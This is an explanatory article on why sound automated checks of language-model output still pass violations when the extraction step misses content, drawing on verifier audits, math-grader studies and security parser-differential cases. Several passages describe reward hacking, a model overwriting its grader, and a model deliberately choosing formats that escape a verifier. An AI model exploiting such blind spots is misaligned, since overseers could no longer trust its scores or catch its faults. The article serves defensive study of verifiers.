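# When the Extraction Step Misses Content: How Violations Pass Sound Automated Checks

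## How can a sound check pass a violation?

Automated checks on the output of language models usually work in two stages. First, a program or another model extracts certain items from the raw text, such as a final answer or a list of factual claims. Then a rule or comparison runs only on those items. Developers use such checks to score models, to train them, and to stop bad outputs before anyone acts on them. If the first stage misses a violation, the rule never runs on it, so improving the rule cannot fix the problem.

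Suppose a company requires a citation for every factual claim in its research assistant's answers. One answer contains five claims, and four have citations. The fifth has none, and it is in a part of the answer that the extractor handles badly. The extractor returns only the four cited claims, the rule finds a citation for each, and the answer passes. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, describes a training method that uses this rule and warns that extraction failures on particular types of output could create blind spots.

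The path from text to verdict looks like this:

raw output → extraction step → extracted items → check → verdict

A verifier returns a verdict in two steps. The extraction step turns the raw output into items, and the check tests those items. Here, a check is sound if it fails every bad item it receives. A sound check does not make the verifier sound, because the verdict also depends on what the extraction step sends to the check.

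Verifiers matter most when their verdicts are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to one prompt, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the responses that score above their group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier error in *Checking the Checkers*. They credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making RLVR popular, and say the method is appealing because its reward is cheap and needs no human annotation.

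When no simple program can decide whether an answer is good, developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output against a reference answer or a list of criteria. A judge model can handle phrasings that a string comparison can't. It can also do the extraction, after which an ordinary program applies the rule.

### The form of the rule and the direction of error

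A missed item can cause the verifier to pass a bad output (a false acceptance) or fail a good one (a false rejection). Which error occurs depends on the form of the rule, and this can be shown by logic alone.

Some rules require every extracted item to be acceptable. If extraction misses an item, such a rule can pass when it should fail, because the missed item may have been the only bad one. A miss can never make the rule fail when it should pass, because the remaining items face the same conditions as before. Prohibitions have the same form. For example, "the code contains no dangerous call" amounts to "every extracted call is permitted".

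A comparison with an answer key works in reverse. The extracted answer has to equal the reference, so there has to be an extracted answer. If the extraction step returns nothing, nothing matches, and a correct response fails. (An extraction step that picks up the wrong passage is less predictable. A response may mention the right number on its way to a wrong conclusion, and a verifier that reads the earlier number will accept it.)

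The citation rule combines both forms, since it requires that for every claim some citation exist. If the extraction step misses a claim, the verifier may accept a bad answer, and if it misses a citation, the verifier will reject a good one. In practice the second mistake is much easier to notice, because people complain when their properly cited answers fail, but nobody complains about an answer that passed.

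When the extraction step misses a claim, a score that divides one count by another can rise or fall. The *Faithfulness* metric in Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, extracts the claims in a response, checks whether the documents support each one, and divides the number supported by the total. A response with ten claims, eight of them supported, should score 0.8. If the extraction step misses one unsupported claim, the score rises to 8/9, or about 0.89, and if it misses both, the score is a perfect 1. Missing one supported claim instead lowers the score slightly, to 7/9, or about 0.78.

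Measured errors tend in the direction this reasoning suggests, although the measurements mix extraction with other causes. Gupta and Joshi find that rules that match an answer against a reference mostly err by rejecting, while rules that test only a stand-in for the intended property err by accepting. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on the family of checker.

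### Empty lists and unreadable inputs

If the extraction step returns an empty list, a rule about every item passes no matter what the output contained. Logicians call a statement about all members of an empty set vacuously true, and a pass that rests on one is called a vacuous pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) takes the term from model checking, a method of verifying hardware and software designs, and looks for vacuous passes in the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. It reports 47 such checks in code that had already shipped and passed review.

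Their clearest example is a check meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the same list of references that it used to validate the citations it found. An invented case from a series of law reports outside that list did not match the pattern, so the check never examined the citation, and it passed. This is missed content in the strict sense, but a check can also pass vacuously without an extraction error. For example, if an agent deletes the file it was supposed to produce, a search for faults in the file will find none.

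A rule can also pass a soundness check because it covers nothing. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 independently written clauses, each meant to deny some class of requests. A clause failed the soundness check if it covered any request that the system had granted. Twelve clauses passed because they covered no requests at all. One source rule restricted registered private receivers, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. A separate test deliberately used everyday names for things that the system stored under technical names. This produced six clauses that covered no requests, and all six passed. The remedy was to also require each clause to cover at least one request, which took no extra computation.

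The Python testing tool pytest uses a version of this remedy. According to its *Exit codes* page, pytest returns code 0 when it collected tests and all of them passed, and code 5 when it collected no tests. A build script that treats only 0 as success will therefore not count a run without tests as a pass.

Requiring the extraction step to return at least one item catches only the case where it returns nothing. In the opening example, the step extracts four claims from the answer, so the answer would meet the requirement even though its fifth claim was never checked.

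When the extraction step cannot parse an input, the verifier must either accept it (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes failing open as a design flaw. It attributes the flaw to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and warns that failing open gives administrators a false sense of security.

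Often nobody consciously chooses whether a verifier fails open or closed. A programmer may write code that catches a parsing error and returns an empty list. The verifier then fails open if the next step applies a rule about every item, since an empty list satisfies any such rule, and fails closed if the next step compares the list with a reference.

One difficulty with failing closed is that an unparseable file may mean either bad work or a broken checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide between the two by who was responsible for the file. If the agent was, they treat "nothing to check" as a failure by the agent rather than a malfunction of the checker.

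When measuring a verifier, it helps to treat crashes and timeouts as a third category, separate from acceptances and rejections. Xin (2026) does this in *Where the Verifier Fails* and reports verdict coverage, the share of outputs on which a verifier returns any verdict. One of the four mathematics verifiers in Xin's audit returned a verdict on only 87.3% of a set of correct answers, but all of those verdicts were right. Without the third category, a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer of some type would appear to have a false acceptance rate of zero on that type.

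Neither policy catches a partial miss. A check fails closed only when there is an error, and an extraction step that returns four of five claims doesn't raise one.

### What a blind format costs

A verifier catches a violation only if the extraction step passes it on and the check then fails it. The chance of detection is the product of the two:

detection rate = extraction recall × sensitivity of the check

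Extraction recall is the share of relevant items the extraction step passes on. Sensitivity is the share of extracted violations that the check flags. With a perfect check, sensitivity is 1 and the detection rate equals the recall, so further work on the check cannot raise it. The formula requires recall on violations, because recall measured over all items will overstate the detection rate if violations tend to occur where extraction is poor.

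Suppose the check is perfect and the extraction step catches 97% of claims in ordinary text, roughly what Ball reports for the strongest extractors in CAPE, whose error rate was 3.2%. Suppose also that it catches none in one particular format. If a share *p* of all violations appears in that format, then

detection rate = 0.97 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*

The verifier detects about 92% of all violations when 5% of them are in the blind format, just under half when 50% are, and about 19% when 80% are. The extraction step and the check stay the same, so detection falls only because more of the violations are in the blind format.

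If 100 of every 1,000 claims lack a citation, the verifier reports 92 violations in the first case and 19 in the last. A team that tracked only the reported number would see violations fall by almost four fifths, even though the number of uncited claims had not changed.

Repeated chances to catch a violation don't help with the blind format either. If an output has three violations in ordinary text and the verifier's misses are independent, all three go undetected only about 27 times in a million. When all three are in the blind format, they go undetected every time. The rise to 80% is an assumption chosen for the example, but it shows why average recall is a poor guide. A test set of ordinary text would give a recall of 97%, and one with a few examples of the blind format would give about 92%. A developer could not derive 19% from either figure without knowing how recall varies by format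 and where future violations will fall.

### Four faults with similar symptoms

A wrong verdict alone does not show that the extraction step missed an item. Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter RLVR, and distinguishing these points is also useful outside training.

The reference may be wrong, so that the verifier compares a good answer with a bad key. This reportedly affects 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The extraction step may also miss or garble the item. On MATH, a set of competition problems, changing only how a verifier extracts answers can shift scores by up to ten points. Even if the item is extracted correctly, the check may be too weak to judge it. Xin found a verifier that tolerated errors up to a fixed proportion of the reference, so once the reference reached 10,000, it accepted every tested answer that was off by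 one. Finally, the model may tamper with the grader, for example by overwriting the program that evaluates it.

What follows is about missed extraction, and the other faults matter mainly because people confuse them with it. One can distinguish them by manually giving the check the items that a careful reader would have extracted. If the verdict becomes correct, the extraction step was at fault; otherwise, the fault lies with the reference, the check or the integrity of the grader. Better extraction would not help with what Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, where the item is present and the criterion is exacting, but the party being judged supplied the value that the check relies on.

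Missed extraction is closely related to the parser differential, a long-standing problem in computer security in which one program checks data for another but the two read it differently.

### Accident, training and intent

The extraction step may miss a violation by accident, because the task or the training data led the model to use a format that the step doesn't handle. The share of violations that escape then depends on how the model ordinarily writes, and there is no particular reason for that share to grow.

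Training can make violations that pass the check more common, even if the model doesn't plan to exploit it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls an incorrect output that the verifier accepts a silent false positive. The paper assumes that the model cannot see the verifier's source code during training. When the verifier rewards a silent false positive, similar outputs become more frequent. This is one route to reward hacking, which means gaining reward from a verifier without doing what its designer wanted.

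Training can act on a miss in this way only if the miss is systematic, meaning that it depends on a property of the output such as its format. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, contrast systematic errors with random noise and point out that a model may learn to trigger or avoid the systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false acceptance is exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In the worked example, the misses caused by the blind format are systematic by construction, but whether training can reinforce that format depends on how often the model already uses it. The 3% of misses in ordinary text may be close to random, in which case training has little to reinforce.

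For the evasion to be deliberate, the model would have to represent, in some form, that a format escapes the extraction step, and choose the format for that reason. The resulting text could be identical to an accidental miss, so inspecting the output cannot show whether the evasion was deliberate. If the missed format becomes more common as training proceeds, reinforcement is a more likely explanation than intent. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model dropping the format when it believes no verifier is running, or reasoning in which it identifies the gap and decides to use it.

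## What has computer security learned about checkers that read data differently?

In computer security, one program often inspects data that another program will use. A mail server scans an attachment before the recipient's mail program opens it, and a login library checks a message before an application relies on it. If the two programs parse the data differently, an attack can pass the inspection.

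### Insertion and evasion

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) is an early and detailed account of this problem. It covers network intrusion detection systems, which copy the traffic on a network and look for signs of an attack. Traffic travels in small units called packets. The detection system reassembles the packets into a stream and searches it for signatures, which are strings of text that known attacks contain. The paper uses a standard model in which event generators turn traffic into events and analysis engines look for attacks among the events. The event generators correspond to the extraction step, and the analysis engines correspond to the check.

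Insertion happens when the monitor accepts a packet that the target computer rejects. An attacker can use these packets to add meaningless characters to the monitor's copy of an attack, so that the signature no longer matches. The target discards the extra packets and receives the attack intact. Evasion happens when the target accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's copy lacks part or all of the attack. Ptacek and Newsham considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging than insertion, because an attacker can conduct an entire session in packets that the monitor rejects.

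Evasion is a loss of extraction recall. In insertion, the monitor collects every character of the attack, along with extra ones. A signature has to match consecutive characters, so extra characters in the middle break the match and the monitor misses the attack. An extraction step can therefore cause a false acceptance by returning too much as well as too little. Similarly, an uncited claim can pass the citation rule if the extraction step mistakes something else for a citation.

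Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion, which depends on the monitor being less strict than the target, but increases evasion, which depends on it being stricter. A monitor avoids both only if it is exactly as strict as the target, and most monitors watch many targets that differ from one another.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR, a monitoring engine on which users could build a detection system. They sent a well-known web server attack in different arrangements of packets. In almost every test, a target computer printed whatever it received, so they knew whether the attack had arrived.

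All four products detected the attack in ordinary packets, but none detected it when the same data arrived in fragments, even though fragmentation is a normal way to carry large packets over the internet. A separate test confirmed that NFR could reassemble fragments, but NFR could not match signatures in a stream that had arrived in fragmented packets. So a program may be able to parse a format and still fail to apply its check to the result.

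The results also illustrate the trade-off over strictness. RealSecure and NFR accepted invalid packets in all three insertion tests but detected an attack carried in the packet that opens a connection. SessionWall-3 correctly ignored the invalid packets in those three tests but missed the attack in the opening packet.

RealSecure even had two ways of reading traffic, a signature engine and a playback feature that let administrators watch a session. The playback feature did less checking than the signature engine and displayed out-of-order packets without reordering them. An administrator reviewing a session this way could therefore see something quite different from what the target had received.

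A monitor cannot resolve some discrepancies from the packets alone. For example, when two fragments overlapped and contained conflicting data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some cases. A monitor without information about the target's operating system cannot determine which data the target will read. Ptacek and Newsham listed nine ambiguities that can be resolved only with information about the target or the network that the packet doesn't contain. A more careful parser would not help, because the data has no single correct reading.

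They suggested that a monitor that cannot reconstruct a stream should at least report it as abnormal. They argued that a connection made up entirely of overlapping segments is almost certainly an attack, because ordinary traffic rarely looks like that. But they conceded that such an alarm would be of limited use, since it wouldn't identify the attack.

A monitor that only watches traffic also fails open by design. If it crashes, the network keeps running without it, so an attacker who can overload it may then go unobserved.

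### Malware scanners

*Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) reported the same weakness in antivirus scanners. A scanner infers a file's type, parses the file to find the parts worth scanning, and then compares those parts with its signatures. Jana and Shmatikov attacked the first two steps. In what they called chameleon attacks, the scanner and the application treat the file as different types, and in werewolf attacks, they parse its internal structure differently. Both kinds of attack leave the malicious code unchanged and alter only the information around it, such as a header that describes the file's layout.

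They tested 36 scanners with five simple viruses. An exploit counted only if the scanner recognised the virus in the original file but missed it in the altered one, and at least one real application or operating system could still process the altered file. They found 45 exploits, and every scanner was vulnerable to attacks of both kinds. The most effective exploit worked on 35 of the 36. Three exploits also got past the scanner Gmail used, although the researchers did not know which product it was.

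This is strong evidence of missed content rather than a weak check. Each scanner had already recognised the virus, and the virus had not changed, so the failure must have come from how the scanner processed the file.

Some of the scanners failed open. In one test, several tried to decompress an entire damaged Windows help file, failed partway through, and declared the file clean. The Windows program that displays such files could still read the part before the damage. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, had a similar fault. If its parser misidentified a program file as corrupt or as using unsupported features, ClamAV skipped a type of signature that made up 85% of its database. It could still return a verdict, so measuring how many files received one would not have revealed the problem.

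Tolerant parsing did not solve the problem either. Many scanners ignored the checksums in archive files because they were built to find malware, not to check files for damage. This created new differences between the scanner and the application, which some exploits used, even though a parser that ignores checksums should in theory accept everything a stricter parser accepts and so miss nothing.

Jana and Shmatikov doubted that a better parser could fix this. To predict how an application will read a file, a scanner has to reproduce the application's behaviour on malformed files, including its bugs, for every application that might open the file. Refusing malformed files would make a scanner unusable, because real files often break the rules of their format. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows program files have structural anomalies.

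Even programs that share a parser may handle the same file differently. When Jana and Shmatikov gave a malformed archive to GNU tar, a standard Linux tool, it extracted the contents and printed a warning. File Roller, a graphical front end for tar, reported a failure because tar had returned an unusual exit code.

More recent systems may use machine learning for part of this work. In Gmail's malware pipeline, for example, a learned model identifies the type of each file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how attacks on that model can weaken or bypass the whole pipeline. The later stages depend on the file type being correct, whether a model or hand-written rules identified it.

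### Why two programs disagree

Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* traced 18 publicly known examples to eight root causes. They chose examples whose cause was clear from public information, so the survey cannot show how common each cause is. The table gives one example of each cause.

| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Programming mistake | Android used one program to verify an app's files and another to extract them. The verification program read a length as a number that could be negative, so it could verify different bytes from the ones that Android extracted. |
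| Disagreement about where a field ends | A certificate authority could read a whole domain name and issue a certificate to its owner, while a browser stopped reading partway and displayed the name of a bank. |
| Errors that spread from one format to another | Two programs in the video-calling service Zoom disagreed about an invalid character. As a result, the server could read one chat message where the recipient's program read two. |
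| Different ways of standardising the input | Two web servers in a product from F5 Networks simplified the same web address differently. The front server forwarded a request that caused the server behind it to return a restricted file. |
| One program ignores an instruction that the other obeys | GitLab's front server ignored a header that changed the type of a request. A request could therefore reach the main application without the rewriting that its real type required. |
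| The format allows contradictory entries | An Android app package could contain two files with the same name. Android verified one and installed the other. |
| A person understands the data differently from the program | A PDF viewer reported a valid signature, but the reader could not easily tell whether someone had changed the document after signing it. |
| Unclear specification | Developers disagree about whether an underscore may appear in the host name of an email address, because the answer depends on three separate specifications. |

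Some of these faults were simple to fix. Zoom's problem came from a software library that lacked a validation step, and the library's developers added one. GitLab fixed its upload flaw in version 12.7.4, according to its *How to exploit parser differentials* (2020).

In other examples, neither program has a bug on its own. If a web address gives two values for the same parameter, the standard library of the Go programming language returns the first and Django, a Python framework, returns the last. Both behaviors are documented. A team testing the programs separately would find that both work as intended, and the problem would appear only when one checked requests for the other.

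Ali and Smith also found that the usual definition of a parser differential, which assumes a valid input that two parsers interpret differently, is too narrow. In many real cases the input is invalid, and the problem arises because both programs accept it anyway. In others, such as GitLab's upload flaw, the two programs identify the same parts in the input and disagree only about what one part means.

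### Recent cases

In March 2025, the maintainer of ruby-saml fixed a flaw that let an attacker log in as someone else. Applications use this library for single sign-on, which lets a person log in once and then use many applications. Under the SAML standard, an identity provider sends each application a message that names the user. The message often travels through the user's browser, so the application has to verify that nobody has altered it.

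A SAML signature covers the user's details only indirectly. It covers a small block of data that contains a digest, a short value computed from the details. The application must therefore confirm both that the signature matches the block and that the digest matches the details.

The library used two different XML parsers for this work. As GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains, an attacker could write a message in which the two parsers found different signatures. The library would then check a genuine signature against a genuine block, and forged details against a forged digest. Both checks passed even though the forged digest did not come from the genuine block. An attacker who had one valid signature from an organisation could log in as any of its users.

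Researchers found the flaw in November 2024, while GitHub was considering whether to adopt the library. A second exploit defeated the planned mitigation eight days after the first report. The maintainer then released version 1.18.0, which kept both parsers because removing one would have broken compatibility with existing applications. GitHub thought the more fundamental fault was that nothing linked the two comparisons. If the library had taken the digest from the block it had already extracted to verify the signature, the attack would have failed even with two parsers.

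The first fix for an older line of releases was incomplete. In March, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed version 1.12.4 as patched, but in December, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) listed the same version as vulnerable. A companion record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), describes a separate flaw in the step that converts XML to a standard form. Given invalid input, that step could return an empty string, and ruby-saml would compute a digest of the empty string as if the conversion had succeeded. This closely resembles a vacuous pass, since the library went on to the next comparison without any content to check. Version 1.18.0 fixes both flaws.

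GitLab, a software development platform, had a simpler flaw of the same kind. Its users can define an online workspace in a configuration file. The file format lets a file inherit settings from another, but GitLab did not allow this, so a check written in Ruby rejected any file in which it found the inheritance option. A separate program, written in Go, then processed the files that passed. GitLab's *Devfile parser arbitrary file write* reports that a user could write the option in a form that the Go program recognised but the Ruby check did not.

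The rule prohibited the option, so when the check missed the option, it wrongly accepted the file. This was serious because the Go program had a flaw in how it handled inherited files, and only the check kept such files away from it. By combining the two flaws, a logged-in user could write files anywhere on the server. GitLab (2024) rated the vulnerability, which one of its employees had found, 9.9 out of 10 for severity and released patched versions on January 25, 2024.

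Email filters have the same problem with attachments. Administrators of the mail server Exim can block attachments by file extension, to keep out executable programs, for example. Rapid7's *CVE-2024-39929* (2024) describes how Exim misread some filenames that spanned several lines. The rule then checked the wrong name, so a blocked type of file could reach a user's mailbox. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2024-39929* (2024), links to the patches.

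Finding such discrepancies has mostly depended on manual work. *Inbox Invasion* (2025), a Black Hat conference talk, presented a systematic method for finding differences between attachment detectors and mail programs. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026) is draft guidance for mail servers on handling malformed or ambiguous messages, including by validating them on arrival and decoding them strictly.

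Public advisories record the same class of flaw in the permission checks of AI coding agents.

### What carries over to AI grading

A verifier for model outputs can fail at the same point as a malware scanner. ClamAV's behaviour illustrates a risk for any verifier with several checks. If the verifier skips some of them because of a parsing problem, its verdict may look the same as if it had run them all.

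The network monitors' trade-off over strictness also applies to answer extractors. An extractor that recognises only one format will miss correct answers in others, and a more tolerant one is more likely to pick up the wrong passage. A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by adjusting the extractor's strictness, but cannot remove both that way.

Security experience also suggests that fixing discrepancies one at a time is slow. Jana and Shmatikov thought each flaw might be easy to fix but estimated that scanners had thousands of them. A developer who adds a format to an answer extractor after every complaint faces a similar problem, and will receive few complaints about the formats that cause false acceptances.

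These numbers should be read very differently when there is no attacker. An attacker looks for unusual inputs on purpose and may need only one that works. Jana and Shmatikov therefore counted a scanner as vulnerable if a single exploit succeeded, so their finding that all 36 scanners were vulnerable doesn't measure how often an ordinary infected file escapes detection. A gap that would be critical in a login system may hardly affect a benchmark score if the model's ordinary writing rarely triggers it.

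Reinforcement learning is somewhere between these cases. It favours whatever earns reward, but only among outputs the model already produces, whereas an attacker can study a scanner and design a file to evade it. The security results show that such gaps are common in mature, widely used software, but not that training will find them.

Unusual formatting is also weaker evidence in grading than in security. Ptacek and Newsham could treat a stream of overlapping segments as a probable attack because honest senders almost never produce one. A language model may use an odd layout only because of its training data, so an alarm for odd layouts would mostly flag harmless responses.

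In security, the program that acts on the data also determines what the data means. Ptacek and Newsham could tell whether a monitor had missed an attack by looking at what the target computer printed. No such program exists for an essay or a mathematical explanation. The standard is a careful reader's judgement of which answer is final or how many separate claims a paragraph makes, and careful readers may disagree. Measuring extraction recall on prose therefore requires people to judge what the extraction step should have returned. The security comparison is closest when another program acts on the output, as when an interpreter runs model-written code or a shell executes an agent's command.

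The second program also restricts what an attacker can do. Jana and Shmatikov had to discard any altered file that the target application could no longer process, since a virus does no harm if the application can't open the file. If nobody uses a training response afterwards, it can be useless to any reader and still earn a reward, as long as the verifier accepts it. In this respect a training verifier is easier to exploit than a malware scanner, because an output has to satisfy one program instead of two.

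However, a developer has more control over the model than a mail server has over its senders. A mail server that rejected every malformed file would block a lot of legitimate mail. A developer can ask the model for one format and fail every response that does not use it, though this also rejects correct answers in other formats.

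## How often do answer graders fail to extract the answer?

Researchers have studied mathematics graders the most, because each problem has one final answer and a reference to compare it with. Such a grader finds the final answer in the response, normalises it, and compares the result with the reference. Normalising puts the answer in a standard form, for example by deleting spaces or turning a formula into an object that algebra software can handle. Finding and normalising the answer make up the extraction step, and the comparison is the check.

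Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a response ends with "So the probability is 1/2." A grader might extract everything after the word "is", including the full stop. If normalisation removes the full stop, the response passes. If it doesn't, the grader compares "1/2." with "1/2" and fails a correct response because the strings differ. A line break after the answer can have the same effect.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the grader for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, failed at all three steps: extracting answers, converting them and comparing them. The grader extracted an answer only if a fixed sentence introduced it. It could not convert intervals, matrices or a percentage sign, and it reduced one equation to the 0 on its right-hand side. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

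Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, replaced this grader with its own Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models. On a set of 1,324 hard problems, the average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The gains varied widely. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put the final answer in a box with a LaTeX typesetting command, and the old grader could not extract boxed answers. Hugging Face did not report how many of the newly accepted answers should have been rejected. Some are a matter of judgement, since a strict teacher might not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

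### Finding the answer

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, isolated the effect of extraction by applying different rules to the same 1,319 responses by the model Qwen3-8B to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A rule that took the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and one that took the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which first looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Verma did not label the responses by hand, so the experiment shows how much the score depends on the rule but not which score is most accurate.

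*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, reports an even larger effect on 4,000 responses by the same model to MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The prompt required a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model had learned in training to box its answers. A grader that searched only for the requested line gave a score of 18.55%. The score rose to 78.15% when the grader also searched for a box, and Math-Verify gave 96.35%. The post attributes the first gain to extraction and the second to recognizing equivalent expressions. The first attribution is sound because the comparison stayed the same, but the second is less certain because Math-Verify changes both the extraction rules and the comparison.

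The post also regraded the model after further training had made its responses shorter. The model was trained to imitate a more concise version of itself, not to satisfy a grader, but its score from the narrowest grader rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, while its Math-Verify score fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. Some responses now gave the answer only on the "Answer:" line, which Math-Verify could read only if it held a number or simple arithmetic. A second pass over that line recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses. Extraction recall therefore depends on both the grader and the model, and it can change when the model's style does.

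Developers sometimes report how often an extraction step returns nothing, but this rate is a poor substitute for recall. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports it for a parser based on text patterns. On the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, the parser failed on 97.6% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the next larger one. Some of those responses may have contained no answer. An extraction rule cannot find an answer if the model is cut off before reaching it. When Verma stopped Qwen3-8B after eight tokens, or a few words, its GSM8K score was 0.08%, compared with 93.18% at a limit of 1,024 tokens.

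A very low failure rate can also mislead. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that its extractor found nothing in fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K responses. As a last resort, however, the extractor took the final standalone number. Almost any response to a word problem contains a number, so the low rate doesn't show how often the extractor picked the right one.

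### Rewriting correct answers

Measuring a grader's errors normally requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Xin avoided this with metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and gave each verifier the original and the rewrite. The rewrite is correct by construction, so any rejection is a false rejection. A rewrite that changes the meaning tests for false acceptance in the same way.

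The audit used 43 transformations in 14 categories, 4,990 reference answers and four verifiers, and produced 307,420 verdicts. Two verifiers were configurations of Math-Verify. The default looks for LaTeX and the other looks for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. The table shows how they handled the equivalent rewrites.

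| Verifier | Share accepted | Verdict coverage | Share accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's default configuration and 74.1% of those by its other configuration. Both configurations accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. Xin's breakdown suggests that better cleaning of the text would remove most of these errors, which earlier work had attributed to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

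The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent pairs, partly because they serve different purposes. The count covers every category, including 8,313 pairs of kinds that the plain-expression configuration isn't meant to handle, whereas Xin's table scores each verifier only on the categories it is meant to handle. Whatever the reason, the disagreement matters to anyone comparing two published scores, because papers rarely state the configuration. For example, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found through a manual check that Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction written in LaTeX's larger display style. In Xin's audit, the default configuration accepted a fraction in that style and the plain-expression configuration rejected it.

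The table mostly doesn't measure whether a verifier can find the answer in a response. Some verifiers are designed to receive an answer that another program has already isolated, so Xin did not count it as an error when a verifier rejected a correct answer that was boxed or followed the words "The answer is". Xin reported those results separately, and they are the closest to a test of finding the answer. Default Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of the boxed answers and 39.6% of those after the phrase. The string normaliser, which has the highest acceptance rate in the table at 95.2%, accepted none of the boxed answers.

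Xin created 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers synthetically, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin describes the order of the verifiers as unchanged, but the string normaliser fell from first to second, just behind the cascade. The audit is also weak evidence of how often these errors occur in practice, since real responses don't contain the 43 kinds of rewrite in equal numbers. Xin trained no model and did not estimate the effect on any benchmark score.

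### When the verifier returns no verdict

The cascade's only failure on the equivalent pairs was that it sometimes returned no verdict. This happened on 3,967 of the 31,266 pairs, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions (such as 2/4 for 1/2) and all 634 sets. Its developer should therefore work on the parser, not the comparison.

The code around the verifier determines what happens to the missing verdicts. If that code turns a crash into a reward of zero, every unreduced fraction fails. If it drops the crashed cases, the final score excludes all unreduced fractions, and a reader couldn't tell this from the score.

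The cascade made no errors on the pairs it judged, but every answer in that test was correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would have had the same record. The cascade also accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it judged, because its weak check let them through once the reference reached 10,000. The other three verifiers accepted none.

### Answers that models actually wrote

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based verifiers on real responses in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from several models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each response as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's labels closely matched human labels on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

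They reported precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. This recall is for the whole verifier, so it differs from extraction recall. The table gives recall on responses from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column comes from a separate test on general science questions.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
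|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The verifiers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, with precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science. But they rejected between 5% and 22% of correct answers in mathematics and between 42% and 65% in science. Verl, which mainly compares strings, had the lowest recall on every dataset. Math-Verify's recall was lower for the stronger reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules handle badly.

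In their examples of false rejections, the comparison failed. In one, the grader rejected the model's answer of 45° because the reference was π/4. The study's design also hides some extraction failures, because GPT-4o received only the extracted answer, not the full response. If the extraction step had picked the wrong passage, GPT-4o would have judged that passage.

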